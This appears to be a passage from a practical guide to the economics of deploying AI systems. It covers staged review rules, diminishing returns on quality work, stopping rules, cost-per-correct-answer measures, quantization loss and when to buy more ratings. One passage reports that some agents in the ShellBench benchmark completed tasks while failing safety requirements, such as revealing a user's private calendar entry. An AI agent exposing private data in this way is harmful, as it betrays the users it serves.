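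In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. A physician checks the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and reviewers then sample about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting each class separately is a good design, because 250 correct renewals of a blood pressure drug are little evidence about diabetes drugs. In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board nevertheless strongly recommended suspending the pilot, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports.

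Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and the company, any change to the acne pilot's safety protocol also needs written approval from all parties. The company therefore can't relax the reviews on its own in response to good early results. Epstein, by contrast, could change his threshold without asking anyone.

A shop can stage its own release in the same way, with rules for both moving on and returning to an earlier stage. Its agents might check every summary at first, then a random 50 a week, returning to full checks if three or more of the 50 name the wrong remedy. If the true error rate is 2%, this rule raises a false alarm in about 8% of weeks. If the rate climbs to 8%, the chance of returning to full checks in any given week is 77%. A new version of the model should restart at the first stage, since the earlier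 results came from a different system.

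## When further improvement costs more than it is worth

LinkedIn's *Musings on Building a Generative AI Product* (2024) describes how the company built an AI assistant for job seekers. The team had a basic framework running within days and 80% of the basic experience it wanted within a month. It then spent four more months trying to get past 95% of the full experience. Quality scores rose quickly at first but soon levelled off, which discouraged the engineers because the first month had made them think they were nearly done.

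These percentages are rough, and LinkedIn doesn't explain how it measured them. The first is a share of a "basic" experience and the second of a "full" one, so some of the extra time went on a larger product. The Decoder's *LinkedIn shares insights into the challenges of putting LLMs to work* reports that the team reached 95%, but LinkedIn wrote only that it was trying to pass it. LinkedIn kept going because it expected more than 99% of answers to be great, according to Juan Bottaro, one of the engineers. He told CIO Dive that a product that "completely messes up" one time in five is fine for many uses but wasn't for LinkedIn.

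Models have improved a lot since early 2024, and later accounts only partly match LinkedIn's. In 2025 Anthropic wrote in *How we built our multi-agent research system* that "the last mile often becomes most of the journey." The same year, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel that agents would need a decade of work and that the bottleneck was "actually making it work". But *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes him saying later that, with the coding models available that December, he couldn't remember the last time he had corrected one.

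That is one expert's impression of code, which he can run and test. On other work, even the best models still fail often. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of single attempts and succeeded three times in a row on 48.8% of tasks. Newer models still seem to go through the slow stretch, but on harder work.

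### Why the last faults cost the most

Further improvement gets harder partly because rare faults are hard to find. If 20% of complaint summaries fail, a rater who reads 100 will find about 20 failures to learn from. If 1% fail, the rater has to read about 2,000 to find as many. Confirming that a fix worked also takes more grading. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the failure rate has halved, a team needs to grade about 200 outputs from each version if the rate fell from 20% to 10%, and about 2,300 if it fell from 2% to 1%.

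The remaining faults tend to have many causes, and each fix can damage outputs that were fine before. Suppose a new instruction repairs half of the bad summaries but spoils 0.5% of the good ones. It would raise an 80% pass rate to 89.6%, but at a 99% pass rate it would spoil about as many summaries as it repaired.

Some of the faults that remain late in development are hard to recognise. LinkedIn underestimated how difficult it would be to detect false statements, which a rater can catch only by checking the facts. Faults that a program can recognise take much less work to remove. LinkedIn's model had to write requests to other software in a fixed format, and it got the format wrong about 10% of the time. The engineers studied the common mistakes and wrote ordinary code to repair them, which cut the error rate to about 0.01%.

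A low pass rate can also come from one common fault. On the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right place, but only 152 passed. Of the rest, 331 failed only because they didn't name the files that supported their choice, which the request required them to do. A team should count its failures by cause before assuming that further progress will be slow.

### A rule for stopping

Further improvement is worth paying for while

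outputs × reduction in failure rate × cost per failure > cost of the work

Suppose a company produces 50,000 outputs a year, and each improvement in the table costs $6,000.

| Pass rate | Failures avoided per year | Saving at $2 per failure | Saving at $40 per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 90% | 5,000 | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| 90% to 95% | 2,500 | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| 95% to 97.5% | 1,250 | $2,500 | $50,000 |

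If each failure costs $2, the company should stop at 90%, because the second step would cost $6,000 and save $5,000, but if each failure costs $40, it should continue. The second step breaks even at $2.40 per failure, so a manager who can't estimate the cost of a failure exactly only has to decide whether it is above $2.40. A calculation like this can also set the aspiration level that Simon's satisficing rule takes as given.

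Later steps usually cost more. If each step costs twice as much as the one before, starting at $6,000, the company whose failures cost $40 each should stop at 97.5%, because halving its failures again would cost $48,000 and save $25,000. If a company will replace the system in six months, every saving in the table halves, and at $2 per failure even the first step would cost more than it saves.

Engineers who keep online services running have used the same reasoning for years. Google's *Embracing Risk* considers a service with $1 million in revenue that could raise its share of successful requests from 99.9% to 99.99%. The improvement is worth $900, so Google advises against paying more than that for it. Google also warns that one increment in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the last. It treats a reliability target as both a minimum and a maximum, because engineers who far exceed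 it could have spent that time building something else.

### Editing, narrower use and waiting

A company can also reduce the harm from failures without improving the model, by having a person check the outputs. Suppose the model produces 50,000 outputs a year with a 90% pass rate, and each uncorrected failure costs $40. Leaving the failures alone would cost $200,000 a year. If a reviewer catches every failure, and it costs $1 to check each output and $2 to correct each bad one, the total would be $60,000.

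Checking also changes how much improvement is worth. Going from 90% to 95% saves only $5,000 in corrections, less than the $6,000 it costs. But if the company could reach 99%, it could stop checking and accept $20,000 of failures. It should therefore pay up to $40,000 a year to go from 90% to 99%, even though stopping at 95% would lose money.

Another option is to use the model for fewer requests. Suppose a fifth of the complaints involve several orders, and these account for half of the failures. If staff summarise those 10,000 complaints for $3 each, the company spends $30,000 and avoids 2,500 failures, or $12 per failure avoided. This is worth doing if each failure costs the company $40, but not if each costs $2.

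The company could also wait for a better model. In *What We Learned from a Year of Building with LLMs (Part III)*, Yan, Bischof and colleagues (2024) recommend "strategic procrastination", which means building only what is needed now and leaving obvious improvements to the model's provider. At $2 per failure, delaying the step from 80% to 90% costs the company about $833 a month. If a new model will bring the same gain for free, waiting is cheaper than $6,000 of work as long as the model arrives within about seven months.

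Waiting for a new model is safer for faults that affect every customer of the provider. Yan and colleagues give the example of output in the wrong format, which LinkedIn wrote its own code to fix. A new model is less likely to learn one shop's refund rules, so the shop has to supply those itself. Building an evaluation set is also worth doing now, because the team will need it to test the new model.

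### The price of an adequate output

For choosing between models, Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, propose dividing the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds:

cost-of-pass = cost per attempt / success rate

A model that costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds half the time has a cost-of-pass, the expected cost of one correct answer, of $0.20. Erol and colleagues compare this with the cost of hiring an expert. For hard mathematics, models that reason at length before answering often had the lowest cost-of-pass, even though each attempt cost more. Taking a majority vote of three or four attempts didn't reduce the best available cost-of-pass on any of the six datasets.

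The models in that study are now obsolete, but the method is easy to apply to the leading models in *ShellBench*:

| Model | Pass rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | $0.19 | $0.31 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | $0.83 | $1.34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | $1.10 | $1.76 |

Astra costs $0.91 more per attempt than Sol and has a pass rate 1.1 percentage points higher, so each additional pass costs about $83. By the stopping rule, Astra is the better choice only if a failure costs more than that. Astra's advantage also depends on the agent program that runs the model. In OpenClaw, one of the five tested, Sol passed slightly more often than Astra at about a sixth of the cost.

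Paying the most doesn't guarantee the best result. In the healthcare and finance parts of its DAYJOB benchmark, Surge AI found that the most expensive configuration, Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort, wasn't among those with the best score for their cost.

A company that needs consistent results can use a stricter measure of cost. *Claw-Eval* (2026) divides the cost of three attempts by the share of tasks that a model solves all three times. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 70.8% of tasks all three times, at $2.67 per task solved, while GLM 5 Turbo solved 57.1%, at $0.58. GLM 5 Turbo is cheaper by this measure, but it leaves more tasks that someone else has to finish.

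Cost-of-pass has a serious gap, because it assumes that recognising a good answer is free. Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, a study from BMW, add the cost of human work:

cost = [G + V + H(1 − R)(1 − S)] / [1 − R(1 − S)]

Sturm and colleagues set the cost of checking an answer (V) at $0.10 and the cost of answering by hand (H) at $1. Suppose generating an answer costs $0.01 (G) and the user has a 50% chance of trying the model again after a wrong answer (R). A system that is right 90% of the time (S) then costs $0.17 per correct answer, while one that is right 5% of the time costs $1.11, more than doing the work by hand.

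Setting the formula equal to H shows that a system saves money only if

S > (G + V) / H

whatever the value of R. In this example the system must be right more than 11% of the time. The bar is higher when checking takes longer. In GDPval, running the model and reviewing its work took about 28% of the time needed to do the task by hand, so the model's work would have to be satisfactory at least 28% of the time.

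In the BMW study, an unaided model answering questions about vehicle defects cost $1.43 per answer, so it was worse than having no model. Systems that first looked up relevant records cost the most per request but the least overall, because people had fewer wrong answers to deal with. The formula assumes that users spot every wrong answer.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, compare models by adding up the cost of running the model, the cost of waiting for it, and its error rate times the cost of an error. On difficult mathematics questions, reasoning models were the better choice once an error cost more than $0.01, if speed didn't matter. If waiting cost $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $10. They conclude that companies automating meaningful work should usually use the most powerful model, since errors cost far more than computation. This advice makes sense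 when the stronger model is clearly better, but it helps little in *ShellBench*, where the top three nearly tie.

A large price ratio can also be unimportant if the sums are small. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) tested ways of matching classical texts with their translations. An agent with an additional audit cost 5.2 times as much as a single request to the model. The audit had no clear benefit on passages that people had already prepared, though it helped a great deal on whole documents. But model usage for all 452 texts cost at most about $6.

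### Quality lost to cheaper inference

Developers can make a model cheaper to run, often through quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) measures how such changes affect the output. Kaplan ran two small models on 220 prompts and had an LLM judge rate every response from 1 to 7. For each prompt, he ran the unmodified model twice and compared the modified model's rating with the average of those two runs' ratings. The two unmodified runs also showed how much ratings vary when nothing has changed.

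Reducing the numbers from 16 bits to 4 made no measurable difference. At 3 bits, Alibaba's Qwen model lost 0.7 points on average and Meta's Llama model lost 1.8. Qwen lost about 0.5 points on English prose and 1.1 on hard problems in mathematics and programming. With another shortcut, which skips the model's later layers, Qwen lost 0.7 points on prose and 2.5 on the hard problems, so a team that tested only on prose would miss most of the damage. The number of mathematics problems Qwen solved fell from 19 of 27 to 6.

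Kaplan counts a version as equivalent if its average loss is reliably below 0.3 points. That threshold may be too generous for a company that cares about failures, because an average loss of just under 0.3 could mean that nearly one output in twenty has fallen from a 7 to a 1. It would be safer to measure the change in the failure rate as well. The cheaper version is worth using if the saving per output exceeds the added failure rate times the cost of a failure. If it saves 1 cent per output but adds one percentage point of failures at $2 each, the company loses a net 1 cent per output.

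These results come from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and larger models usually lose less when developers quantize them, so a team would have to repeat the test on its own model.

### When to buy more ratings

Grading also costs money, so more of it is worthwhile only if it could change the decision. If 99 of 100 outputs pass and the threshold is 90%, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate runs from 94.6% to 99.8%, and grading another 100 outputs would almost certainly lead to the same choice.

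When the result is close, the most that further ratings can be worth is

chance that the current choice is wrong × loss if it is wrong

Suppose a system would save $10,000 a year in staff time and produce 50,000 outputs, with each failure costing $2. It breaks even at a pass rate of 90%. After a small test, the manager thinks there is a 75% chance that the true rate is 94% and a 25% chance that it is 86%, so she would release it. If the rate is 86%, she loses $4,000 a year. Knowing the true rate would be worth at most 0.25 × $4,000, or $1,000, for a year's use. At $2 per rating, she should never buy more than 500 ratings, and probably fewer, because ratings don't give certainty. With 20 times as much money at stake, the spending limit would be $20,000.

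In Kaplan's study, the number of prompts needed rises steeply as the interval narrows, from about 70 for ±0.2 points to 220 for ±0.11 and about 1,100 for ±0.05. Seventy prompts would have been enough to reject 3-bit Llama. For the 4-bit version, 220 were enough to show that the loss was within the 0.3-point limit, so another 880 would have cost money without changing the choice.

Rating the same text again changed Kaplan's scores much less than having the same model answer the same prompt again, so he recommends spending on more prompts rather than a better judge. Cheap graders, such as those RAND tested, let a team afford more ratings.

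### The case for very high reliability

A company that stops improving a model when 90% of its outputs are acceptable may be badly underestimating the cost of a failure. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 failures cost $2 and one costs $100,000. The average cost is about $102, but a team that examines 200 failures has an 82% chance of seeing only $2 ones. That team would conclude that going from 90% to 95%, which prevents 2,500 failures a year, saves $5,000, when the true expected saving is about $255,000.

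Counting failures equally can hide this problem. Google compares a contacts app that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else. The number of errors may be the same, but Google would shut the service down to fix the second. In *ShellBench*, 9.9% of the attempts that met every correctness requirement still failed a safety requirement. On one task, an agent could use a private calendar entry to choose a clinic appointment but mustn't reveal the entry in its reply. The 9.9% is probably too high, because people who rechecked 17 of the safety failures the judge reported confirmed only 10. It also doesn't distinguish minor faults from dangerous ones. Still, an agent can complete a task and do something the user wouldn't want.

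The company's accounts may also omit harm to other people. Zellinger and Thomson estimate the price of a wrong medical diagnosis at $333, which is the average malpractice payout multiplied by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit. That may be a fair estimate of a hospital's legal bill, but it leaves out nearly all of the harm to patients who never sue.

Long tasks are another reason to keep improving. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any error ruins the task, its chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ. The number of steps at which its chance of success falls to one half is

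ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 36% | 34 |
| 99% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 78% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 |

Raising a model's success rate on each step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task it can finish half the time. Suppose the company's 50,000 outputs are the steps of 1,000 tasks. If each failed step costs $2, the improvement saves $500. If the cost is instead $100 for each failed task, the improvement saves about $17,300, because about 173 fewer tasks fail.

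Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by assuming that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Their experiments show that the first assumption can fail. They gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as more words arrived. The best model in one group, Qwen3-32B, was nearly perfect on the first step but made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Models also became more likely to make a mistake after seeing their own earlier mistakes, except for models that reasoned before answering.

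The 61% in the table would be too high if accuracy fell over time, and too low if the agent noticed and corrected its errors. A company can also have a person check a long task after every ten steps, so that an error spoils at most ten steps instead of fifty.

Finally, users may lose trust suddenly. A support agent who reads 20 summaries a day sees two bad ones daily if 90% pass, and about one a week if 99% pass. If she goes back to reading every complaint, the company loses the benefit of the good summaries too. The evidence for this is mostly the judgment of practitioners, such as those at LinkedIn and Google, and it doesn't show at what error rate people stop using the output.

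Google also argues that users stop noticing improvements at some point, because someone on a 99% reliable phone can't tell 99.99% from 99.999%. This argument is more convincing for a failed connection, which the user notices and can retry, than for a summary that says "replacement" instead of "refund", because the agent may not notice the error until the customer complains again.

The company can adjust the stopping rule to meet most of these objections by counting whole tasks instead of steps and including lost users and harm to others in the cost of a failure. The rule then works well for faults that are common enough to measure and easy to undo, such as a missing order date in a summary that an agent reads alongside the complaint. Stopping at 90% may be right for such faults.

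Very high reliability is easier to justify when errors build up over many unchecked steps, or when one failure could do serious, irreversible harm. In the second case, the company often can't estimate the cost of a failure because the worst one hasn't happened yet, so it needs a gate instead of an average. Limiting the harm a failure can do may also work better than making failures rarer. For example, the shop could stop improving its summaries and still require an agent to approve every large refund.
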